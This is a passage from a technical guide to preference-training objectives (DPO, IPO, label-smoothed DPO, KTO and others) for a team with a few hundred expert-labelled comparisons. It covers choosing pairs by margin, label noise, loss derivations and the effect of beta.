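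Oh and colleagues used pools of 10,000 examples, compared the models after 625 training steps, and tested only one selection method, so their results are weak evidence about the first 300 labels or about rules that seek diversity. Still, a team working with a recent model of several billion parameters has no strong reason to expect active selection to add more than a few points. Random choice from a pool that covers the expert's field evenly is a sensible default. Held-out pairs should be drawn at random either way, because pairs picked for their scores don't represent ordinary use.

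### Large margins or small ones

Other research examines which pairs to keep from a set that is already labelled. Its results conflict, partly because "margin" refers to two different quantities. The explicit margin is the gap between the scores that an outside judge or reward model gives the two answers. The implicit margin is the gap between the answers' implicit rewards under a DPO-trained model. For a labelled pair, either margin can be negative, which means that the rejected answer scores higher than the preferred one.

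Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, favour pairs with large margins. They reason that labels are most likely to be wrong when the two answers are close, and that wrong labels weaken what the model learns. To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000-pair subsets chosen in different ways, with GPT-4 as judge.

| Pairs used for training | Summaries | Dialogue | General instructions |
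|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest explicit margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Explicit margins near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Both margins combined | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

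Every subset with margins near zero did worse than random choice. Large margins usually helped, but large implicit margins did much worse than random choice on summaries. The combined score avoided such failures by converting each margin into a probability that the label is correct and multiplying the odds. For example, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 combine to 0.86, while 0.8 and 0.2 combine to 0.5.

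Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, also found that DPO works best on pairs with large gaps in their ratings. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels in UltraFeedback, and performance fell as the gaps narrowed. The narrow pairs still had some use. Running DPO on the easier pairs and then SFT on the preferred answers from the 7,387 closest pairs raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended questions, from 9.4% to 14.4%. But the same model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark, fell from 20.4% to 16.6%.

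Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins, because the DPO gradient is larger for a pair the model can't yet rank than for one it already ranks correctly. Across four datasets, this selection beat five other methods, and it beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases. Statistical theory also supports the choice. In logistic regression, the information in a label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of that label, so a label is most informative when p is 0.5.

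Both arguments for small margins depend on correct labels. A wrong label on a pair the model ranks correctly also produces a negative margin and a large gradient. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by signed margin, so they start with the most negative ones, the group that did worst for Deng and colleagues.

The two studies used different models to compute the margins, which may explain part of the conflict. Deng and colleagues used a small model trained on 2,000 random pairs, while Qi and colleagues used models that had already completed full preference training. A pair's value also depends on the model being trained. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different SFT sets and then trained both versions on the same three preference sets, the preference set that worked best for one version worked worst for the other.

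Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured the value of each preference pair more directly in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025). For 5,000 pairs, they calculated how closely each pair's gradient matched the average gradient of 3,000 validation pairs. Training on the pairs with the lowest match made the model worse on new pairs, and training on those with the highest match led to overfitting. The middle third gave the steadiest improvement. A team with 300 labels can't copy this method because the method needs far more validation pairs than the team has.

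*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) ranks pairs by difficulty, measured by validation loss. It reports that flipping the labels of the hardest 40% brought only marginal gains, so most of those labels were probably not wrong. The method keeps the easier half of the data, but larger models benefited more from difficult pairs, so the right cutoff depends on the model's capacity.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, offer the most useful way to reconcile these findings. They score each pair by subtracting the size of the implicit margin from the size of the explicit one, so the score is high when an outside judge sees a clear difference that the model has not yet learned. In their tests on two instruction-tuned models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, training on the 40% of pairs with the highest scores gave better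 results than training on the same number chosen by either margin alone.

Their example of a labelling error shows why the score uses the sizes of the two margins and ignores their signs. The reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 points higher, while the language model scored the right one 5.5 points higher. A signed difference would be 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and would put this pair near the top of the list. Subtracting the sizes gives 0.7, which is below average.

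An expert can apply part of this rule without a reward model by skipping pairs in which neither answer seems clearly better. Pairs of nearly identical answers are also risky because training on them can lower the probability of both answers. But some close pairs contain the fine distinctions for which the team hired a specialist, so the expert should skip only those where choosing would be a guess.

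The quality of the preferred answer may matter more than the gap between it and the rejected one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that varying the rejected answers while holding the preferred ones fixed changed the results little. Improving the preferred answers consistently improved the model, even when the gap stayed the same. Selecting for large margins may therefore work partly because it selects pairs that contain a good answer. If one in three of the model's answers is acceptable, two samples include at least one acceptable answer 56% of the time and four samples 80% of the time, though someone then has to pick which two of the four to compare.

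### New pairs or repeated labels

Three hundred labels can cover 300 pairs once or 100 pairs three times. Suppose each label is correct 80% of the time and errors are independent. With single labels, about 60 of the 300 pairs will be wrong. With three labels per pair, the majority is wrong when at least two of the three are, which has a probability of

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104,$$

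so about 10 of the 100 pairs will be wrong. A cheaper version gets the same accuracy by asking for a third label only when the first two disagree. This happens 32% of the time, so each pair needs 2.32 labels on average and the budget covers about 129 pairs.

| | One label each | Three labels each | Third label only if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 300 | 100 | 129 |
| Wrong pairs | 60 | 10 | 13 |
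| Correct pairs | 240 | 90 | 116 |
| Information in the verdicts | 83 bits | 52 bits | 67 bits |

Labelling new pairs provides more total information than labelling the same pairs again, at any level of label accuracy, as long as the new pairs are as informative as the first ones. This is because a repeated label partly duplicates the information that earlier labels already provided.

New pairs can also add new prompts, which may break an accidental link between length and quality in a way that a second label on the same pair can't. Feng and Yang saw a collapse with 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts. Narrow coverage may have caused it, although overtraining could also explain it. In the simplified model of Aouad and colleagues, cutting the number of pairs from 300 to 100 lowers the supported KL budget from 1.9 to 1.1 nats when 1% of answers are relevant to a typical prompt.

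*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) provides some evidence for variety at a larger scale. One of the 13 data-cleaning methods it compares keeps 6,000 prompts with as many different topic tags as possible. This method raised the average reward on three of four datasets compared with training on the uncleaned data.

The argument for labelling a comparison more than once is that DPO readily learns labelling errors. Deng and colleagues found that training loss fell as fast on the pairs with the most negative margins as on those with the most positive margins, but the models trained on the negative-margin pairs were far worse. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that the labels were right.

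Repeated labelling helps only with errors that vary from one label to the next. An expert who holds a mistaken belief will repeat the error, and so will colleagues who share the belief. Majority voting also does little for near-ties. If labellers pick the better answer 55% of the time, the majority of three votes is right only 57.5% of the time.

To estimate how noisy the labels are, the team can have about 30 pairs labelled a second time, ideally by another expert. If both labellers are right 80% of the time and err independently, they will agree on 68% of pairs. Much lower agreement suggests that the instructions need work before the team buys more labels.

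Beyond that trial, most of the budget should go to new prompts, with some labels held back for rechecking suspicious pairs. Yeh and Li's results suggest using reward models to find these pairs. Their best method scored both responses in each pair with six public reward models and removed the pair if more than half of the models scored the rejected response higher. This gave the highest average reward on all four datasets, raising it from 6.0 to 7.3 on one set of human preferences. Flipping the labels instead of removing the pairs worked less well on every dataset, and on one it cut the average reward from 6.3 to 3.2.

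Those gains were measured with another reward model, so they may partly reflect biases that reward models share. In a specialist field, the expert may be right even when all six models disagree with the expert's label. It is therefore better to use the votes to choose which pairs the expert should recheck than to delete or change labels automatically.

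## Choosing the training objective: DPO, IPO and their variants

Spending most of the label budget on new prompts gives broad coverage, but the expert then judges nearly every pair only once. With a single label, the preferred answer has an observed win rate of 100%, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows and has no minimum at any finite margin. IPO and several other objectives change the loss to address this or related problems.

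### Why DPO has no stopping point

Suppose many people judge the same pair and a share p of them prefer the first answer. The average DPO loss on the pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta h) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta h).$$

Its minimum is where σ(βh) = p, which means

$$h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin h of about 13.9. If only one person judges the pair, p is 1, the second term disappears, and the loss keeps falling as h grows. A larger β makes the loss fall faster for the same margin, but no value of β gives the loss a minimum.

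A few extra labels per pair solve only part of the problem. If 80% of experts would prefer the first answer, three experts chosen at random will still all agree 52% of the time, and five will all agree 33% of the time.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, traced the weakness to what DPO maximizes. They start from a general objective,

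$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where μ is the distribution that produced the compared answers, τ sets the KL penalty, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. One choice of Ψ is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of y beating y′ equal r(y) − r(y′), so the objective becomes the usual reward minus a constant. RLHF and DPO therefore both maximize the average log-odds of winning.

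Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, and no finite KL penalty can outweigh them.

RLHF has the same flaw in theory. Azar and colleagues argue that it does less damage there because, in practice, reward models underfit and developers regularize them, which keeps the rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

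In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) reach the same conclusion for datasets with one labelled pair per prompt. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss doesn't depend on the reference model, whatever β is. They add that real training never reaches this minimum because of the limited number of steps, weight decay and the model's structure. A run on 300 pairs in batches of 32 makes only about ten updates per pass, so a short run may end while the margins are still modest, and the choice of objective matters more the longer training continues.

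### Deriving IPO

IPO replaces the log-odds with the win probability itself, so Ψ is the identity function. Let g(y) be the probability that answer y beats an answer drawn from μ. This win rate takes the place of the reward in the DPO derivation, and the same algebra gives the optimal policy:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{g(y)/\tau}, \qquad h^*(y,y') = \frac{g(y)-g(y')}{\tau}.$$

Two win rates can differ by at most 1, so the optimal margin can never exceed 1/τ.

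The win rate of an answer that appears in only one comparison is unknown, but Azar and colleagues prove that the comparison's label can be used instead. Let I be 1 if y beats y′ and 0 otherwise. Minimizing the average of (h − I/τ)² gives the same policy as minimizing the average squared difference between h and h*. The proof works because h is a term for y minus a term for y′, and the average of an answer's labels over opponents drawn from μ is its win rate.

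This step requires both answers to come independently from the same distribution, as two samples from one model do. Pairing an expert's own text with a model's draft violates this requirement.

Each labelled pair enters the average in both orders. With the preferred answer first, I is 1. With the order reversed, I is 0 and h changes sign, which makes no difference once squared. The average of the two losses is

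$$\tfrac12\left[\left(h-\tfrac1\tau\right)^2 + h^2\right] = \left(h-\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4\tau^2}.$$

The last term is constant, so training can ignore it. This leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

At τ = 0.1, IPO's target margin is h = 5, which multiplies the preferred answer's odds against the rejected one by about 150. The pair worked through by hand in the first section had a margin of 8. DPO would keep widening that margin, while IPO would pull it back towards 5.

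If a share p of many labellers prefer the first answer, the IPO loss is smallest at h = (2p − 1)/(2τ). The table compares the two optima at β = τ = 0.1.

| Share preferring the first answer | Best margin, DPO | Best margin, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% (or a single label) | no finite value | 5.0 |

DPO and IPO impose different amounts of restraint when β and τ are equal. At 80% agreement, DPO's optimum multiplies the odds by about a million and IPO's by about 20. DPO would need a β of about 0.46 to match IPO's optimum at that level of agreement. An experiment that compares the two methods with β equal to τ is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

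Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that has two answers. The first always beats the second, and the reference model picks each half the time. DPO moves all the probability to the first answer at every τ. Under IPO, the first answer has a win rate of 3/4, because it is compared with itself half the time, which counts as a tie, and the second has a win rate of 1/4. The best policy under IPO picks the first answer 99.3% of the time at τ = 0.1, 62% at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 10, so τ controls how far the policy moves from the reference model.

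They then trained small policies on sampled comparisons. One dataset had three comparisons, in which answer a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on a at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large. DPO also drove the probability to zero for an answer that never won. In a set of 300 pairs with 600 different answers, each answer appears only once, so no rejected answer has ever won.

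These are toy problems, and Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work. IPO can also overoptimize on real models, so training still needs monitoring despite the finite target.

### What IPO does with a wrong label

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' handbook, describes IPO as more robust to noisy labels because a mislabelled pair has bounded influence. This is true of the target margin. At τ = 0.1, a wrong label sets a target margin of 5 in the wrong direction, whereas DPO would keep increasing the margin in that direction indefinitely.

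A few wrong labels can dominate an IPO update if they fall on pairs the model otherwise ranks confidently. Suppose the model has learned the right rule from other pairs, so that a mislabelled pair has h = −5 relative to its label. IPO's gradient with respect to the margin is proportional to the distance from the target, so it is now twice as large as at the start of training. DPO's gradient at β = 0.1 has grown by only about a quarter, and it can never exceed twice its starting size. Suspicious labels therefore still need rechecking under IPO, despite its finite target.

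### Objections to IPO

In *Margin Adaptive DPO*, Rho (2025) objects that IPO gives every pair the same target, 1/(2τ), however strong the preference. Rho accepts that this curbs overfitting on easy pairs, where one answer is obviously better, but argues that it can be too conservative on more informative ones.

Rho trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize Reddit posts and compared IPO and DPO with MADPO, a new method that weights each pair by its estimated margin. MADPO's net win rate (wins minus losses) was 65 to 68 points against IPO and 31 to 35 against DPO. IPO therefore probably did worse than DPO, although Rho reports no direct comparison between them. The training set was a large public dataset in which many pairs provide evidence about each rule.

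This objection has less force when each pair has only one label, because DPO then also has the same target for every pair, an infinite margin. Margins can still differ under either loss because the model learns features that the pairs share. If the pairs consistently favour naming an interaction but disagree about length, naming an interaction can produce a larger margin than length does.

The second objection is that h depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves h unchanged. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected answers log probabilities of −120 and −115, and training lowers both to −130. The log ratios are −10 and −15, so h is 5 and the IPO loss at τ = 0.1 is zero,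 even though the preferred answer is now about 22,000 times less likely than before.

Azar and colleagues make the same point in the appendix to their own paper. If the comparisons cover only two of three possible answers, infinitely many policies minimize the IPO loss, because the loss doesn't constrain the third answer's probability. A few hundred pairs leave almost every possible answer uncompared. DPO has the same weakness, so training with either objective can make the preferred answers less likely.

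A third problem arises with pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, count a pair as correctly ranked if the policy gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. Let c be the log of the ratio of the reference model's probability for the rejected answer to its probability for the preferred one. The policy ranks the pair correctly only when h is at least c, so the DPO loss on the pair must fall to −log σ(βc) or lower.

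IPO's finite target can prevent this. In the example above, c is 5, so a margin of exactly 5 leaves the two answers equally likely. If c were 10, the IPO loss could reach zero with the rejected answer still about 150 times as likely as the preferred one. Halving τ to 0.05 would raise the target to 10, but for every pair.

DPO can correct any ranking in theory but rarely does in practice. Chen and colleagues trained three models on a public set of human preferences. In the run they plotted, which used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrong rankings by the time validation loss was lowest. It mostly widened the margins of pairs already in the right order.

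Correcting more rankings may not make the model better. A longer answer usually has a lower probability because it has more tokens, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. Once the policy had moved far from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

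Hu and colleagues prove a limit on a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. If the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, then under mild assumptions, any setting that improves the model on the poor prompts makes it worse on the good ones, because the loss regularizes all prompts equally. A small specialist set should therefore include some prompts on which the model already does well, at least among the held-out pairs.

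### Softening the labels

Label smoothing gives DPO a finite target with a one-line change. It treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta h) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta h).$$

The minimum for a pair with one label is at h = (1/β) log((1 − ε)/ε). With β = 0.1, this is about 22 at ε = 0.1 and 13.9 at ε = 0.2, both finite but still well above IPO's 5. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) describes this method, also called conservative DPO, as an approximation to the correct likelihood when labellers sometimes flip their labels.

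The team can estimate ε from the trial in which a second expert relabels about 30 pairs. If the two experts agree on 68% of them, the estimate is 0.2. With only 30 pairs, a sampling error of one standard deviation would move it to about 0.14 or 0.28. Even a rough estimate is better than assuming ε is zero, as plain DPO does.

Robust DPO, the method that *Provably Robust DPO* goes on to propose, aims to cancel the effect of the flips. It subtracts the loss for the opposite label and rescales the result:

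$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta h) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta h)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The robust DPO loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. Suppose 80% of experts prefer an answer and 10% of the labels are then flipped, so only 74% of the recorded labels favour it. At β = 0.1, the flips lower the margin that minimizes the plain DPO loss from 13.9 to 10.5. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers it further, to 8.1, while robust DPO restores it to 13.9.

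That correction depends on having many labels for the same pair, or for very similar ones. With a single label, robust DPO worsens the unbounded growth of the margin. The second term keeps falling as h grows, so the loss has no lower limit. At ε = 0.1, the gradient on the margin never drops below a fifth of its starting strength, whereas under plain DPO it fades towards zero. Smoothing is the better choice for a team with a few hundred pairs, each labelled once.

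*ROPO* (2024) argues that neither method is noise-tolerant in most cases, meaning that the best policy on noisy labels generally differs from the best policy on clean ones. The margins of 8.1 and 13.9 above are an example for smoothing. This matters less with few pairs, because they are too few to recover the exact clean optimum anyway, and the aim is to limit the damage from each wrong label.

A hinge loss offers another way to stop. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, give this version of a method called SLiC:

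$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{hinge}} = \max(0,\; 1-\tau h).$$

The loss reaches zero at h = 1/τ, or 10 at τ = 0.1, and stays at zero for larger h. Unlike IPO, it doesn't reduce a margin that has passed the target, so training on other pairs can still increase that margin.

### Using the strength of a preference

A labeller often knows that one answer is far better than the other, but a binary label doesn't record this. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, add the missing information to the loss:

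$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ODPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta h - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha\log\big(s_w - s_l\big).$$

Here s_w and s_l are quality scores for the preferred and rejected answers, and α scales the offset Δ. With α = 1, a gap of one point gives an offset of zero, which is plain DPO, and a gap of three points gives an offset of 1.1. For the pair with βh = 0.8, an offset of 1.1 would raise the loss from 0.37 to 0.85 and the factor that scales the gradient from 0.31 to 0.57, so strong preferences keep influencing the model for longer.

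Amini and colleagues report that ODPO improved most on DPO when pairs were few, but their smallest set had 5,000. In one experiment, they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to produce less toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost by half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well as ODPO. In another experiment, they steered film reviews towards positive sentiment across a range of β values. With 5,000 pairs, ODPO produced all of the best trade-offs between sentiment and KL divergence.

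A classifier supplied the scores in both of those tests. ODPO's advantage was smaller when the scores came from human quality ratings of summaries. Its win rate against DPO ranged from 48% to 62% across five sampling temperatures, with 100 test prompts at each, so most of these results are compatible with a tie.

ODPO's loss also keeps falling as h grows, so it doesn't solve the problem of the unbounded margin. It is appealing for a small set because it gets more information from each expensive judgement. The expert has already read both answers and can add "slightly better" or "much better" in a second or two. These ratings are worth collecting even if the team starts with another objective, since they also help identify near-ties.

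Rho's MADPO does almost the reverse. It trains a reward model on the pairs, then gives more weight to pairs with small estimated margins and less to easy ones. Most of its advantage came from increasing the weights. That change alone gave a net win rate over the untrained model of 80 to 83 points, compared with 42 to 45 for DPO. As in pair selection, favouring close pairs also amplifies labelling errors. A reward model trained on 300 pairs would estimate the margins poorly, so MADPO is hard to recommend at this scale.

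### Single ratings and objectives without a reference model

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh and colleagues, does without pairs. It uses single answers, each marked good or bad. Let ρ be the log of the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's, and let z be an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model. In its basic form, the loss is

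$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} 1-\sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z)\big) & \text{for a good answer,}\\ 1-\sigma\big(\beta(z-\rho)\big) & \text{for a bad answer.}\end{cases}$$

Developers can weight good and bad answers differently when one kind is much more common. The gradient shrinks when an answer's implied reward is very high or very low, so an answer whose label strongly contradicts what the model has learned has less influence on training. This limits the harm from wrong labels but also makes it harder to correct the model's mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends KTO for large collections of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, for sets in which, say, 90% of answers are good, and for noisy labels.

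None of those recommendations is specific to a few hundred labels. If a hospital already has a log of staff ratings, KTO can use it. Converting expert comparisons into single ratings is a worse idea, because an expert shown two bad answers still has to pick one, and KTO would then train the model as if that answer were good.

Other methods drop the reference model. SimPO compares the average log probability per token and requires the preferred answer to lead by a fixed amount γ:

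$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

ORPO combines SFT on the preferred answer with a penalty based on odds. If P(y) is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log P(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{P(y_w)}{1-P(y_w)} - \log\frac{P(y_l)}{1-P(y_l)}\right).$$

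Both save memory, and averaging over tokens reduces the effect of answer length, which is often an accidental cue in small sets. ORPO can also combine SFT and preference training into one stage. But the loss no longer measures how far the policy has moved from a model that already writes well, and a few hundred pairs can't replace that information.

Chen and colleagues tested a related change by multiplying the reference model's term in the DPO loss by a factor between 0 and 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when the factor was larger. This is a reason to keep the reference model when training pairs are few, since with a weaker reference term, fitting the pairs better was a less reliable sign of better answers.

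### Adding a term that protects good answers

An SFT term addresses the objection that h fixes only a ratio:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\log\pi(y_w\mid x).$$

If the log probability of the preferred answer falls from −120 to −130, the added term rises by 10α, even if the margin looks perfect. The same term works with IPO. The term's drawback is that it trains the model to copy every preferred answer, including those that were only the better of two poor ones.

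Other versions take their text from elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues apply the extra term to the original SFT data. Hu and colleagues apply it to samples from the reference model, in an objective called TYPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TYPO}} = \log\left(1+\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)}\right) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The second term needs no labels, so a team with 300 comparisons can draw thousands of samples for it on any prompts. In a toy problem with two prompts, the reference policy was ideal on one and poor on the other. TYPO improved performance on the second prompt without reducing it on the first, and neither DPO nor IPO did both. The supporting proof assumes that the data reflect true preference rates, which a single label per comparison does not provide.

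### Guarantees against overoptimization

Some objectives come with a proof that limits how much worse the trained policy can be than a good alternative. The main quantity in these proofs is the concentrability coefficient, which measures how well the dataset covers the answers a policy would give. For a comparison policy π*, averaged over prompts, it is

$$C^* = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

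where π_data is the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset. If π* always gives an answer that π_data produces one time in ten, C* is 10. If π_data produces the answer one time in a million, C* is a million.

Under a guarantee based on C*, the trained policy will compete with any policy the data cover well. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst value across all policies, including those whose answers almost never appear in the data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, treat this difference as the formal reason that DPO overoptimizes.

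χ²PO and DPO with an SFT term both have guarantees based on C*. The implicit reward in χ²PO uses the sum of the policy-to-reference probability ratio and its logarithm. To predict a label with 90% confidence at β = 0.1 by raising only the preferred answer's probability, the policy must multiply that probability by about 3.5 billion under plain DPO, but only by about 20 under χ²PO. Under χ²PO, the policy can still reach the same confidence by making the rejected answer extremely unlikely.

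Both guarantees require knowing π_data, which is unavailable when the answers come from a mixture of outside models. Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, removes this requirement. It splits the pairs into L equal subsets and trains a separate LoRA on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. To generate text, it uses the lowest probability that any of the models gives, so an answer stays likely only if it is likely under all of them.

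They tested PEPO on UltraFeedback, with the win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 as the measure.

| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points. In the same experiments, plain DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's levelled off. Two or three subsets were enough, and using more made the results worse on two of the models because each LoRA had less data.

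The theory is much less useful for a few hundred pairs. It covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and answers, where the loss relative to π* is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\,e^{R_{\max}}\,|X|\,|A|^2}{N}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. N is the number of pairs, |X| the number of prompts, |A| the number of possible answers, and R_max the range of the rewards. With 300 pairs on 300 prompts, only two possible answers to each, rewards between 0 and 1, and perfect coverage (C* = 1), the expression comes to 3.3. That is more than three times the whole range of the rewards, so the bound rules nothing out, and a real language model has vastly more than two possible answers.

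The number of subsets is also a problem. For the same example, the theorem requires 36 subsets at 95% confidence, which leaves about eight pairs in each. Even the three subsets that worked for Llama would leave only 100 pairs per LoRA.

Sampling both answers in every pair from the reference model is an inexpensive precaution that the proofs support. π_data is then known, and the conditions for χ²PO and for DPO with an SFT term are much closer to being met. Such pairs also satisfy IPO's requirement that both answers come from the same distribution, although Barla and colleagues note that IPO has no guarantee based on C*.

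### DPO and IPO on a few dozen comparisons

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) tests DPO and IPO on very small sets of comparisons, though with only three possible answers and no language model. The answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so a policy that picks evenly among them earns 1.0 on average. The tested policy has a single parameter, and any change to it that raises the probability of the first answer lowers that of the second.

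| Comparisons | Method | Probability of answers worth 1, 2 and 0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, of which 50 compare the answers worth 1 and 0 | DPO | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
| | IPO | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 0.97 |
| 30, spread evenly | DPO | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| | IPO | 0.30, 0.37, 0.33 | 1.03 |

With the uneven set, both methods made the best answer the least likely. Fifty comparisons trained the policy to favour the answer worth 1 over the answer worth 0, which it could do only by making the answer worth 2 less likely. DPOP, a variant that penalizes any fall in the preferred answer's probability, also ranked the answers in the wrong order. AuxDPO, the method the paper proposes, ranked them correctly.

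IPO moved less than DPO on both sets, so it did less harm on the uneven set and less good on the even one. A more conservative DPO setting might have produced the same pattern, so the test doesn't establish that IPO's loss is inherently better. It shows that the balance of the comparisons can matter more than the choice between the two losses. A language model can vary in far more ways than a single number, but training on a narrow set can still change behaviour that none of the pairs covered.

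For a first run on a few hundred pairs with one label each, IPO and DPO with label smoothing are both sensible choices because they need no additional data and their targets stay finite. IPO suits pairs sampled from the reference model. Smoothed DPO suits datasets where an appreciable share of the labels are wrong, since no single pair can dominate an update. If the log probability of the preferred answers starts to fall sharply, the team can add an SFT term to either loss.

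## Setting the strength of regularization and when to stop

IPO and smoothed DPO give the margin a finite target, but a run on 300 pairs may end before most pairs reach it. In that case, how far the policy moves depends mainly on the learning rate and number of updates, and much less on β or τ.

### The two effects of β

Published descriptions of β seem to contradict each other. Mintlify, in a guide to the preference-training library TRL, calls a higher β "less aggressive" because the model stays closer to the reference, while Feng and Yang warn that a larger β can lead to "overly aggressive updates".

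The two descriptions fit different points in training. Where the loss has a finite minimum, the best margin is proportional to 1/β, so a larger β leaves the policy closer to the reference model. At the start, though, a larger β pushes harder. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{d}{dh}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta h)\big] = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h).$$

The gradient weight, βσ(−βh), is how strongly a pair pushes up its own margin, h. At h = 0 the weight is β/2, so a β of 0.5 pushes five times as hard as a β of 0.1. The weight for the larger β also fades sooner as the margin grows. The two weights are equal at a margin of about 5, and beyond that the smaller β pushes harder.

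| Margin h | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0050 (100%) | 0.050 (100%) | 0.25 (100%) |
| 5 | 0.0049 (98%) | 0.038 (76%) | 0.038 (15%) |
| 10 | 0.0048 (95%) | 0.027 (54%) | 0.0033 (1%) |
| 20 | 0.0045 (90%) | 0.012 (24%) | 0.00002 (0%) |

The percentages give each weight as a share of its starting value. They matter because most developers train with Adam, an optimizer that largely cancels the difference in absolute strength. For each model weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes the weight by

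$$\text{learning rate} \times \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

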